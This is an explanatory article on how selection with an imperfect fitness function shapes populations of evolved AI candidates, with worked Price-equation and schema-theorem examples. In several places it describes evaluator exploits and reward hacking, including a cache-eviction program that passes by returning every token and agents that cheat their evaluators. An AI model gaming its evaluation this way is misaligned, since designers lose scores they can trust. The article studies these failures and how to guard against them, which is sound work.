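# How selection on an imperfect fitness function shapes populations of candidate AI systems

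## How evolutionary search works, and how a score can depart from the goal

In evolutionary search, a computer keeps a population of possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, makes altered copies of those that score well, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed one branch of it for engineering problems in the 1960s and 1970s. John Holland developed genetic algorithms, which worked on strings of bits, in the same period. Today the populations often consist of AI systems or parts of them, such as programs, neural network architectures, model weights, prompts, and whole agents.

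A *candidate* is one member of the population. The *goal* is what the designers want from a candidate, whether or not they can measure it. A computer can only rank candidates by something it can measure, so the designers write a *fitness function*, a rule that gives each candidate a number, its *score*. The *evaluator* is the code, tests, simulator or judges that produce the number. For example, someone who wants a program that sorts any list correctly will in practice score it on a few hundred lists. Selection acts only on the score, so traits that raise it become more common. Whether candidates also get closer to the goal depends on how the score and the goal are related in that population.

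### One turn of the loop

A run starts from random candidates or a hand-written seed. The evaluator runs each candidate and records its score. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes program evolution with large language models (LLMs), where the record also holds the source code, the edit that produced it and the model's reasoning. Anyone can use such records to trace a *lineage*, a candidate together with its chain of ancestors or descendants.

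Then the algorithm chooses parents, usually by one of three rules. In fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all scores. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and picks the highest-scoring one. In truncation selection, it ranks the population by score and breeds only from the top, often the top 10 to 50 percent.

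Selection methods differ in how strongly they favor high scorers. Suppose that 95 of 100 candidates do the task as intended and score 1. The other 5 score 3 because they carry an *exploit*, a trait that raises the score through a flaw in the evaluator without serving the goal. Under fitness-proportional selection, these exploiters produce 15/110 of the next generation, or 13.6 percent, because they hold 15 of the 110 total points. In tournaments of two, an exploiter wins whenever at least one is drawn, so their share is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. Truncation to the top half also gives 10 percent (5 of the 50 survivors), while truncation to the top tenth gives 50 percent.

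Suppose the exploit scores 300 instead of 3. The tournament and truncation figures don't change, because those rules use only the order of the scores. Under the proportional rule, the exploiters' share rises to 94 percent in one generation. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this danger in LLM-driven search, where one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and fill the population with its descendants.

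*Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of leaving offspring. If it is too low, the population drifts without improving. If it is too high, near-copies of one early success soon take over the population, and the search stalls before it has tested many alternatives.

Offspring come from mutation, which alters a copy of one parent, and from crossover, which combines two or more. Crossover is meant to bring useful partial patterns (*schemata*, in Holland's theory) from different parents together in one child. Replacement then determines which candidates make up the next generation. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) uses fixed quotas. In a population of *q* programs, the *E* best pass on unchanged, *C* come from crossover and *M* from mutation, with *E* + *C* + *M* = *q*. Other systems keep an *archive* of past candidates, including low-scoring ones,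 and can draw parents from it.

### What the copies inherit

A candidate's genome is the part it passes to its offspring. In older genetic algorithms the genome was a string of bits, and in genetic programming it was a tree of operations. For model weights it can be a long list of numbers, and mutation adds small random amounts to them. *T-GADE* (2026) mentions evolutionary model merging, which searches for a way to combine the weights of several trained models into a new one. When the candidates are prompts, the genome is ordinary text. A system called Promptbreeder evolves both the prompts and the instructions for mutating them.

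When the candidates are neural network architectures, offspring can inherit a parent's design without what the parent learned in training. *EVOM* (2026) evolves networks for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The genome is a program that builds the network, and mutation edits the network's activation functions, capacity, normalization or residual blocks. The system trains each architecture to score it, then retrains the best one from scratch after the search.

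For agents, meaning language models that use tools in several steps, the genome is the workflow, which sets the steps the system takes, their order, and the prompts and tools it uses. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an exploit written into the workflow passes to all its descendants, whereas a single agent that cheats its evaluator does so only for its own lifespan.

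Programs were long hard to evolve because a random change to source code usually breaks it. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a language model to make the changes. The model had learned from *diffs*, which are records of programmers' edits to files, and from the short messages programmers write to describe those edits. To produce a mutation, the algorithm gave the model a program and one of three such messages, for instance "Small change to make_walker function", and the model wrote a plausible edit.

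They compared the diff model with conventional random mutation on a small function that should return the sum of four input bits, modulo two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong modulus) and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs. It never fixed all five in 100,000 trials, but the diff model, with 300 million parameters, did. Random mutation would have to hit on five correct changes at once, which the diff model could make as one coordinated edit.

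Most later systems skip the special training and prompt a general model. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, gave a formal account of genetic programming in which prompts carry out the evolutionary operators. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established the approach, and a growing number of open-source frameworks now extend it. The prompts vary widely. In the comparison in *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), the FunSearch variant shows the model a series of programs from worse to better and asks it to continue the trend, while another variant supplies statistics and failure modes from earlier attempts.

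An LLM introduces its own bias when it mutates programs, though. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines what happens when a model repeatedly mutates a program without selection. In one trajectory, the model produced a short sequence of programs and then alternated between two. A mutation operator with this kind of bias shifts the population regardless of the score, so any account of which traits spread has to consider that bias as well as selection.

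### Noise, omission and exploits

The simplest way a score can depart from the goal is through noise, where the same candidate gets a different score each time the evaluator runs. *Code Evolution for Control* computes a control program's fitness as its total reward per episode, averaged over *K* episodes. With a small *K*, some of the top-ranked programs are there by luck. A larger *K* reduces the error but takes more computing time. If the replacement scheme carries elite programs into the next generation without re-evaluating them, those that scored well by luck keep their scores.

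A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still leave something out. *EVOM* scores its architectures after a short training run, although what matters is their performance after full training. An architecture that learns fast but levels off early will therefore do better in the search than its fully trained performance justifies. *Janus* (2026) deals with evaluations that take so many resources that most candidates never get one. It uses less demanding stand-in evaluators, which are programs written by an LLM, and compares their rankings with real outcomes where it has them. It then includes the ranking errors in the prompts from which the LLM writes the next stand-ins. This is a sensible precaution, but it can only catch errors on candidates that received the real evaluation.

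*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of omission. A language model stores data for every token of its prompt in a KV cache, which can grow about as large as the model's weights when prompts are long. The candidates were short Python programs that decide which tokens' data to keep. In the early runs, the programs discarded 12 percent of the cache, and the evaluator measured how well the model then did on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. Over four versions, the score rose from 76.9 to 85.5. The researchers then tested the fourth version at other compression levels. It scored roughly 20 points below existing methods when it had to discard 25 percent of the cache, and 40 points below at 83 percent. This served as a *held-out test*, an evaluation that selection never used. The 85.5 accurately measured performance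 under mild compression, but the researchers needed programs that worked under strong compression. They moved the search to 83 percent and changed the signals the programs could use.

A larger run in the same project produced an exploit when a mutation deleted the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted number. The resulting program returned every token instead of compressing the prompt, so the language model lost no information and the program got an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues treated this as a missing check in the evaluator. For programs that choose token by token, the evaluator now checks that they return exactly the permitted number of distinct positions, all within the prompt. A program that breaks this rule counts as invalid instead of just getting a low score, with which it could still become a parent.

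The border between omission and exploit is blurry, since one could say that the evaluator "left out" the size of the cache. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the candidate still does the task. The fourth version did choose tokens, though under conditions that were too easy, while the program with the missing slice chose none. Exploits also need a different remedy from noise. Averaging over more runs reduces noise, but a flawed check gives an exploiting program the same high score every time.

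### The Price equation

How fast any of these traits spreads is a matter of arithmetic, and the tool for it comes from biology. Around 1970 George Price, working in London, found an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets it out in this form, here with both terms on the right:

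$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Sort the candidates into types and number the types by *i*. Then:

- $q_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type *i*.
- $w_i$ is the reproductive success of type *i*, the average number of offspring one such candidate leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is its mean over the population.
- $z_i$ is the value of the trait in type *i*. The trait can be anything measurable: program length, speed, the presence of an exploit (1 or 0), or how well the candidate serves the goal.
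- $\bar{z}$ is the population's average of the trait, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the average trait of type *i*'s offspring and the trait of type *i* itself.

Here $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the parent population. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The average trait changes because some candidates leave more offspring than others (the first term) and offspring differ from their parents (the second).

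The first term takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose copying is perfect, so that only the shares change. Offspring of type *i* make up the fraction $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ of the new generation. The average trait therefore changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum_i q_i' z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}} - 1\right) z_i = \frac{\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \bar{w}\,\bar{z}}{\bar{w}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

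If copying is imperfect, the second term is the sum of the types' changes $\Delta z_i$, each weighted by that type's share $q_i'$ of the new generation.

### The exploit's path through the population

In the example of the 100 candidates, fitness-proportional selection makes reproductive success proportional to the score. Only ratios matter in the formula, so *w* can be the score itself, which is 3 for exploiters and 1 for the rest, with a mean of 1.10. Let *z* be 1 for a candidate with the exploit and 0 for one without. The average of *wz* is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the product of the averages is 1.10 × 0.05 = 0.055, so the covariance is 0.095. Dividing by the mean score of 1.10 gives 0.086, which is the increase in the exploit's share. The share rises from 5 to 13.6 percent, the same figure that came from counting parents.

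Now give each honest candidate a worth of 1 to the designers and each exploiter a worth of 0. With perfect copying the population develops like this:

| Generation | Share with the exploit | Mean score | Mean worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 14% | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 59% | 2.17 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 81% | 2.62 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 93% | 2.85 | 0.07 |

Without mutation, selection never lowers the mean score. When *z* is the score itself, the covariance is the score's variance, which cannot be negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this result as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. When *z* is worth, the covariance in the first generation is −0.095, so mean worth drops by 0.086. A designer who plots the mean score sees five generations of steady progress and misses this drop.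 This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

The example uses numbers chosen to make the effect quick, and its shares are expected values. In a real population of 100, the shares would vary by chance, and a single exploiter among 99 honest candidates would die out in the first generation about one time in twenty.

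In practice, copying is imperfect, and the second term can raise or lower the exploit's share. If one in ten copies of an exploiter comes out honest because an edit broke the exploit, the term is −0.014 in the first generation, and the exploit's share eventually settles at 85 percent instead of approaching 100. If instead the mutation operator writes the exploit into 2 of every 100 copies of an honest candidate, the term is +0.017, and the exploit will appear even in a population that began without it. An LLM that tends to write a particular shortcut is a mutation operator of this second kind. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the equation this way, with selection in the first term and the reproduction operators in the second.

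Some biologists think the equation gets too much credit. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who called it the equivalent of a tautology. He accepts that it is an identity, and had himself called it a mathematical tautology years before. But he argues that identities can be useful, as when statisticians split a total variance into its components, and that the critics expect an abstract relation to serve as a concrete model. Both sides have a point about AI populations. The equation alone was not enough to forecast the results in the table above. The forecast also required assuming that exploiters keep scoring 3 and honest candidates 1, and recalculating the covariance in every generation.

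However, researchers can measure both terms if they have logged every parent, child and score. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) did this in *Is information a selectable trait?* with populations of 400 self-copying computer programs. They found strong selection on the information in a program's code, weak selection on its length, and none on a marker they built to be neutral. They also caution that a positive covariance does not show that the trait causes the success. A trait may spread only because it occurs alongside another that selection rewards, which biologists call *hitchhiking*.

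The same arithmetic applies to the repair that Poudel and colleagues made. If the evaluator rejects the exploit, the 5 exploiters leave no offspring, so *w* is 0 for them and 1 for the other 95. The covariance of reproductive success with worth is then 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Dividing by the mean success of 0.95 gives +0.05, so mean worth rises from 0.95 to 1 in one generation. The candidates are the same as before, but the covariance has changed sign. If copying leaves worth unchanged, mean worth rises only while reproductive success covaries positively with worth.

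## The schema theorem and the Royal Road experiments

The Price equation applies to any trait, but it doesn't by itself show how to calculate the effects of crossover and mutation on a particular one. Holland worked out these effects for bit strings in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. His schema theorem gives a lower limit on the expected number of copies of a pattern in the next generation, and many researchers thought it explained why genetic algorithms work. In the early 1990s, Holland, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest built test problems that should have suited a genetic algorithm perfectly, but a much simpler method solved one of them ten times faster than the genetic algorithm did.

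### Schemata and the theorem

A *schema* is a pattern that fixes some positions of a candidate's code and leaves the others free. For six-bit strings, the schema `*1*00*` has a 1 in position 2 and a 0 in positions 4 and 5, and the asterisks mark positions that can hold either bit. Eight strings match it, including 010000 and 111001. The *order* of a schema is its number of fixed positions, here 3. Its *defining length* is the distance between the outermost fixed positions, here 5 − 2 = 3. Schemata of the same order can differ a lot in defining length. For example, `11****` and `1****1` both have order 2, but their defining lengths are 1 and 5.

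Every six-bit string matches 64 schemata, since each bit can be treated as fixed or free. Evaluating one string therefore gives a little information about 64 patterns, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism.

To derive the theorem, suppose that *m* strings in a population of *L*-bit strings match a schema *H*. Their average score is *f*(*H*), and the population's average is $\bar f$. Under fitness-proportional selection, strings that match *H* fill an average of $m\,f(H)/\bar f$ parent slots.

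Crossover then happens to a string with probability $p_c$. In the single-point version, the algorithm cuts two parents at the same random gap between bits and swaps the ends. There are *L* − 1 gaps, and only a cut between the outermost fixed positions can break the pattern. The number of such gaps is the defining length, δ(*H*), so the pattern survives with a probability of at least $1 - p_c\,\delta(H)/(L-1)$. Mutation flips each bit with probability $p_m$, and it leaves all *o*(*H*) fixed bits alone with probability $(1-p_m)^{o(H)}$. Multiplying these factors gives the theorem:

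$$\mathrm{E}[m'] \;\ge\; m\,\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\left(1 - p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{L-1}\right)(1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of matching strings in the next generation. Everything to the right of $m$ is the schema's guaranteed growth factor. If it stays above 1 by a constant margin, the expected number of matching strings grows exponentially.

### A short exploit against a long solution

In an invented example of an imperfect score, candidates are strings of 50 bits, with a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit. An exploit needs two adjacent bits and scores 1.5 times the average, while a genuine solution needs ten bits spread over most of the string and scores 3 times the average.

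| | Exploit (order 2, defining length 1) | Solution (order 10, defining length 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1.5 | 3 |
| Surviving crossover, at least | 0.986 | 0.357 |
| Surviving mutation | 0.980 | 0.904 |
| Guaranteed growth factor | 1.45 | 0.97 |

The solution scores twice as much as the exploit, but its guarantee is below 1, because almost any cut can separate its ten bits.

Short patterns are also more common at the start. In a random population of 100 strings, about 25 carry any given two-bit pattern, but there is only a 9 percent chance that at least one carries a given ten-bit pattern. The exploit therefore usually starts spreading before a solution exists. Once every candidate has it, the population's average score is 1.5 times what it was. A new solution that scores three times the original average is then only twice as good as the current average, and its guaranteed factor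 drops to 0.65.

The exploit that Poudel and colleagues found was short in much the same sense, since deleting a few characters was enough to produce it. But the formula itself doesn't apply to their programs, because a language model doesn't cut code at random points.

Even for bit strings, the guaranteed factors are worst cases. The derivation treats every cut inside the pattern as a loss, although the other parent often supplies the bits that the cut removed. It also leaves out strings that acquire the pattern by combining parts of it from two parents. These omissions hardly matter for the exploit, since only one gap in 49 lies inside it, but they matter a great deal for the solution, whose true growth factor can be well above 0.97. Each factor also holds for only one generation, because both *f*(*H*) and $\bar f$ change as the population does.

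### From the theorem to the building-block hypothesis

A *building block* is a short, low-order schema with an above-average score. According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms succeed by combining these blocks into larger and better patterns. *A natural approach to studying schema processing* (2017) notes that the schema theorem seemed to support this hypothesis because it implies that building blocks are likely to survive.

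But the hypothesis also needs the surviving blocks to combine. In the theorem, crossover appears only as a factor that breaks patterns up, whereas in the hypothesis it is the source of progress. When two short blocks combine, the result is also longer and of higher order, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee of its survival than of either part's. Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, questioned the reasoning that led from the theorem to the hypothesis.

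Holland claimed that a genetic algorithm could efficiently assemble blocks into larger blocks, level by level. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) says that neither the schema theorem nor his other analyses fully supported this claim, but that most of the field accepted it anyway, partly because he endorsed it. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) adds that the hypothesis rests on the assumption that problems contain many basic building blocks. If a problem has few short patterns that raise the score, crossover has little to combine.

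### The Royal Road functions

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, removed that doubt by constructing a problem full of building blocks. Their function scored strings of 64 bits, divided into eight adjacent blocks. A string earned 8 points for each block made up entirely of 1s, 16 more for each adjacent pair of complete blocks (the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on), 32 for each complete half, and 64 for the whole string, for a maximum of 256. If the hypothesis was right, crossover should lead the population directly up this hierarchy to the string of all 1s.

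The genetic algorithm ran 50 times with crossover, at a rate of 0.7, and 50 times without. It used a population of 128 and a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit. The early results supported the hypothesis. The algorithm found the best string after 590 generations on average with crossover and 1,022 without. A hill-climbing algorithm, which improves a single string step by step, did not find it in 256,000 evaluations and reached at most 38 percent of the maximum score.

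Then they removed the rewards for pairs and halves. They expected the search to slow down, because they had meant the intermediate rewards as stepping stones. Instead it sped up, taking 427 generations.

To find out why, they tracked how common each pattern was over time. On the original function, a string with two complete blocks that form a pair scored 32, against 8 for a string with one block. Its copies took over nearly the whole population within a few generations, carrying whatever bits the string had elsewhere, including many 0s. At the same time, the share of strings with a complete block in another position fell sharply, sometimes to zero, and the search had to find that block again. Without the intermediate rewards, the two-block string scored only 16, so its takeover did less damage.

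These 0s are hitchhikers, which add nothing to the score but for a while covary positively with reproductive success. Crossover can separate them from the completed blocks, but it does so slowly when they are close to those blocks. With the settings above, a cut falls between a block and the bit next to it about 1 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a bit 30 positions away. The cut helps only if the other parent has a 1 in the hitchhiker's position, which becomes unlikely once the population consists of near-copies.

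### The hill-climber that won

Forrest and Mitchell followed this up in 1993 with a wider comparison. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest repeated the comparison on a simpler function, R1, which awards 8 points for each complete block and nothing else, for a maximum of 64. They ran the genetic algorithm and three hill-climbers 200 times each.

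| Method | How it moves | Mean evaluations to reach the best string |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation in a population | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill-climbing | Tries every single-bit change and takes the best improvement | Never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill-climbing | Takes the first single-bit change that improves the score | Never within 256,000 |
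| Random-mutation hill-climbing | Flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score drops | 6,179 |

The hill-climbers differ in how they treat changes that don't affect the score. On R1 a block with five 1s scores the same as a block with none, so most single flips leave the score unchanged. The steepest-ascent and next-ascent methods accept only improvements, and they restart from a new random string as soon as no single flip completes a block. Random-mutation hill-climbing also accepts neutral changes. Its unfinished blocks change at random until one of them is all 1s, and after that it rejects any flip that would break the block.

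The hill climber's speed is easy to predict. The first block takes about 301 evaluations on average. Once one of the eight blocks is complete, an eighth of all flips land in it and are wasted, so the next block takes 301 × 8/7 evaluations, the one after that 301 × 8/6, and so on. The sum is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549 evaluations, close to the 6,179 measured in the experiments.

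Mitchell and colleagues also worked out how fast a genetic algorithm could be if it worked exactly as the theory describes. Their idealized version draws a fresh random string at each step and immediately crosses any newly found block into a saved string. For *N* blocks of *K* bits this takes on the order of $2^K \log N$ evaluations, against $2^K N \log N$ for random-mutation hill-climbing. On R1 it averages about 696 evaluations. The method is useless in practice because it requires knowing the right blocks in advance, but it shows how much hitchhiking slows a real genetic algorithm. The idealized version gets an independent sample of every block position at each step, whereas in a real population dominated by one family, most strings repeat the same bits.

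The remedies conflict with each other. Selection has to be strong enough to keep a block once it appears, but weak enough that the string carrying it doesn't crowd out other blocks. A higher mutation rate restores variety but also breaks finished blocks. Mitchell and Forrest write in *Fitness Landscapes* that these requirements are not all compatible and need to be balanced.

In a follow-up on 128-bit strings, the researchers used a population of 500 and weakened selection by raising the score in small steps, from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4, as a string completed larger combinations of blocks. The genetic algorithm now reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill-climber and reached the third in about twice as many runs, but neither method completed the string within a million evaluations. The results were preliminary and came from 37 runs, but they fit the hitchhiking explanation,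 because hitchhikers spread less before crossover separates them from the block when rewards are smaller.

It is still debatable how much of the failure on R1 was due to hitchhiking. Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, built a model of the same algorithm in which bits outside complete blocks were redrawn at random every generation, so nothing could hitchhike. The model needed 18,432 evaluations, far fewer than the 64,490 that a standard genetic algorithm needed with the same settings, but still three times as many as the hill-climber.

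They then varied the population size. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more evaluations in each, and the best compromise they found, with about 500 strings, took 33,041 evaluations. They concluded that the main problem is the number of evaluations needed to maintain a population, and that hitchhiking comes from using a population that is too small. This seems largely compatible with the hitchhiking explanation. A larger population protects against hitchhikers, but on R1 the extra evaluations outweigh the benefit of crossover.

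When a score doesn't fully match the goal, hitchhiking is in some ways harder to deal with than an exploit. An exploit raises the score, so someone who looks for the cause of a sudden gain may find it. A hitchhiking defect, such as a bad default in a program or an odd habit in a language model, contributes nothing to the gain, so the same search may not reveal it.

### Deceptive functions

Every building block in R1 is part of the best string. In some other problems, short patterns that score well lead selection away from the best solution. David Goldberg called such functions deceptive. In one type, called a trap, the score falls as a candidate approaches the best solution.

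Here is a small invented trap with three bits, scored by the number of 1s:

| Ones in the string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The best string is `111`. The average score over all eight strings is 5.375. The schema `0**` averages 6.25 and `1**` averages 4.5. Among the schemata that fix the first two bits, `00*` averages 8.5, `01*` and `10*` average 4, and `11*` averages 5. The averages are the same whichever positions are fixed. Every schema whose fixed bits are all 0s is therefore above average, and every schema whose fixed bits are all 1s is below average, except `111` itself.

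Suppose the three bits lie far apart on a long string, so that crossover reshuffles them thoroughly. If the population starts with half 0s and half 1s, one round of selection cuts the share of 1s to 0.5 × 4.5/5.375, or 42 percent. The share keeps falling, and the population settles on 000. It would settle on 111 only if more than about 62 percent of the bits were 1s at the start. Without crossover, a large population would end up at 111, because it would contain a few copies from the start and 111 scores 10 while 000 scores 9. Crossover prevents this by mixing copies of 111 with other strings, which turns most of those copies into worse strings.

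The 62 percent threshold also helps clarify a dispute about the building-block hypothesis. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) distinguishes the ordinary hypothesis from a much stronger "static" one, under which a genetic algorithm converges on the schemata with the best average fitness over all possible strings. Critics have often attacked the static version. In the trap, the static averages are always higher for 0s, but selection responds to averages in the current population. When 1s are common enough, their average in the population is higher, and the static hypothesis wrongly predicts convergence on 0s.

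The search in this example misses the best string even though the score correctly ranks it first. A population stuck on a poor solution therefore doesn't by itself show that the evaluator has a flaw. The two problems can also occur together, when partial steps toward an exploit raise the score but partial steps toward the real solution don't. For example, a sorting program with one part missing may pass no tests at all, while a program that stores the answers to the test lists scores higher with every answer it adds.

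### Altenberg's critique

The experiments showed that the building-block account could fail on a problem made for it. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price’s Theorem*, explained why the theorem could never have guaranteed success in the first place. He derived it from the Price equation. Let the trait *z* be 1 for candidates that match *H* and 0 for the others, and let *q* be the share that match. With *w* equal to the score, the average of *wz* is *q f*(*H*), so the selection term becomes

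$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} = \frac{q\,f(H) - q\,\bar f}{\bar f} = q\left(\frac{f(H)}{\bar f} - 1\right).$$

Adding this to *q* gives $q\,f(H)/\bar f$, which is the selection factor in Holland's theorem. The crossover and mutation factors bound how much the pattern can lose in copying.

To measure whether a search is succeeding, let the trait *z* instead be 1 for candidates that score above some high threshold and 0 for the rest. The population gains more of these candidates to the extent that parents with high scores have a larger proportion of offspring above the threshold. This covariance is independent of the one for schemata, so a schema can spread rapidly while the search produces no better candidates.

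Altenberg's example is a needle-in-a-haystack function, where one string, the needle, scores high and all others score equally low. Suppose the population already contains the needle. Short schemata that match it have above-average scores and spread, as the theorem requires. But when the needle crosses with another string, the child almost always scores low, and new members of the spreading schemata are no more likely than others to score high.

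Altenberg quotes a related objection from Nicholas Radcliffe. The theorem holds even if the designer assigns bit strings to solutions at random, in which case a genetic algorithm can't be expected to beat random search. Because the theorem holds for good and bad searches alike, it can't explain why the good ones work. Altenberg attributes their success to a fit between the genetic operators and the problem, such that good parents tend to have good children.

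When he applied the same analysis to crossover, schemata reappeared in pairs. Each pair consists of the part of a string that a child gets from one parent and the complementary part it gets from the other. The number of high scorers grows when pairs of fit parts tend to produce fit wholes. He called this the "missing" schema theorem, and it is a precise version of the building-block hypothesis. R1 meets the condition in principle because complete blocks add up, but the trap does not.

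The critique matters less for exploits than for the theory of search, because whether an exploit will spread is a question about the frequency of a pattern, which the schema theorem covers. The theorem fails only as evidence that anything good is spreading.

### Exact equations and effective fitness

Other researchers replaced the lower bound with an equation. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, included the patterns that crossover puts together as well as those it breaks. If *s*(*H*) is the share of the selected parents that match *H*, the share after crossover is

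$$s_c(H) = s(H) - \frac{p_c}{L-1}\sum_{\text{cuts}}\Big[s(H) - s(H_{\text{left}})\,s(H_{\text{right}})\Big].$$

The sum runs over the gaps inside the pattern, and $H_{\text{left}}$ and $H_{\text{right}}$ are the parts on either side of a cut. When the two parts are common but rarely occur together, the product of their *s* values exceeds *s*(*H*), and crossover creates more copies of *H* than it destroys.

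This changes the earlier example. Suppose the population is large and random, and the solution's ten fixed bits are evenly spaced. One string in 1,024 carries the solution, and selection raises this to 3 in 1,024. The product of the two parts' frequencies, averaged over the cuts, is about 1.44 in 1,024, so crossover reduces the solution's share to 2.0 in 1,024, and mutation then reduces it to 1.8. The true growth factor is so about 1.8, almost twice the guarantee of 0.97. The same calculation gives 1.47 for the exploit. Both figures leave out the few copies that mutation creates. In this population the solution grows faster than the exploit, the reverse of what the guarantees suggest.

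The exploit's early advantage comes mainly from being present at the start, when a small population usually contains no solution. By the time a solution appears, the other strings may be near-copies of an exploiter and lack the solution's outermost bits. If so, the worst case is close to what happens.

The figures of 1.8 and 1.47 are examples of *effective fitness*, the score relative to the average that a schema would need for selection alone to produce its actual growth. The solution scores 3 but grows as if it scored 1.8. Stephens and Waelbroeck restated the schema theorem with effective fitness in place of the score. They found no general preference for short, low-order schemata, and found that crossover tends to favor long ones where it creates more copies than it destroys. Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre supported this in *Schemata as Building Blocks* with numerical experiments on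 functions where each bit contributes separately and on functions where the bits interact.

*An Overview of Schema Theory* cites such exact theorems as a reason to separate schema theory from the building-block hypothesis, whose controversies have brought the theory some unjust criticism. That seems fair, but the exact theorems rely on effective fitness, which changes every generation because the shares of all the parts change. Computing it for many generations ahead takes about as much information as running the algorithm.

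### Bloat

Effective fitness also explains how a trait can spread when no evaluator rewards it. In genetic programming, the average program tree tends to keep growing, often with little or no improvement in its score, which researchers call *bloat*. Much of the added code does nothing. It may sit behind a condition that is never true, or add a number and then subtract it.

One explanation for the spread of idle code is hitchhiking, since a successful program passes it to its descendants along with the parts that work. Another is that idle code protects working code from crossover. For example, two programs might have the same score and 20 working nodes each, but one also has 80 idle nodes. If crossover replaces the code at a random node in 70 percent of offspring, and any change to a working node ruins the program, then 30 percent of the shorter program's offspring are intact. In the longer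 program, only a fifth of the changes hit working nodes, so 86 percent of its offspring are intact. This gives the longer program nearly three times the effective fitness of the shorter one.

A simpler explanation, which requires neither effect, is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior. A search that does not select for or against length will therefore drift toward long programs.

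Designers usually respond by limiting program size or by applying *parsimony pressure*, a penalty on length subtracted from the score. Selection then also favors shorter programs, and if the penalty is too heavy, tiny programs that barely perform the task outscore longer ones that do it well.

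## Selection on noisy scores

When the evaluator is noisy, a candidate can spread through luck. Suppose the score equals a candidate's true quality plus a random error, the evaluator draws a new error at every test, and no candidate exploits the evaluator. High scores then come partly from quality and partly from luck, and offspring inherit only the quality.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders face the same problem, since a cow's milk yield depends on her feed as well as her genes. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives their standard formula, which he credits to Jay Lush:

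$$R = h^2 S$$

The *selection differential* S is how far the chosen parents' average score lies above the population's. The *response* R is how far the average of their offspring lies above it. The *heritability* h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage that passes on. For offspring that are copies of a single parent, Walsh uses the broad-sense heritability H², the share of the score's variance that comes from inherited differences. If quality has a standard deviation (a "spread", for short) of $\sigma_q$ and the error has one of $\sigma_e$, then

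$$H^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

This follows from the Price equation with true quality as the trait *z*. Reproductive success *w* depends only on the score *s*, so *z* can be replaced by its expected value given *s*. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, that expected value is H² times as far from the mean as the score is. The selection term Cov(*w*,*z*)/$\bar w$ therefore equals H² times the selection differential, Cov(*w*,*s*)/$\bar w$.

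If true quality and scoring noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of a candidate's scoring advantage is luck. If the algorithm breeds from the top-scoring 10 percent of a large population, the parents score 2.48 above the population mean on average, but exact copies of them would average only 1.24 above it when scored again.

Breeders also write the response as a product:

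$$R = i \times \text{accuracy} \times \sigma_q$$

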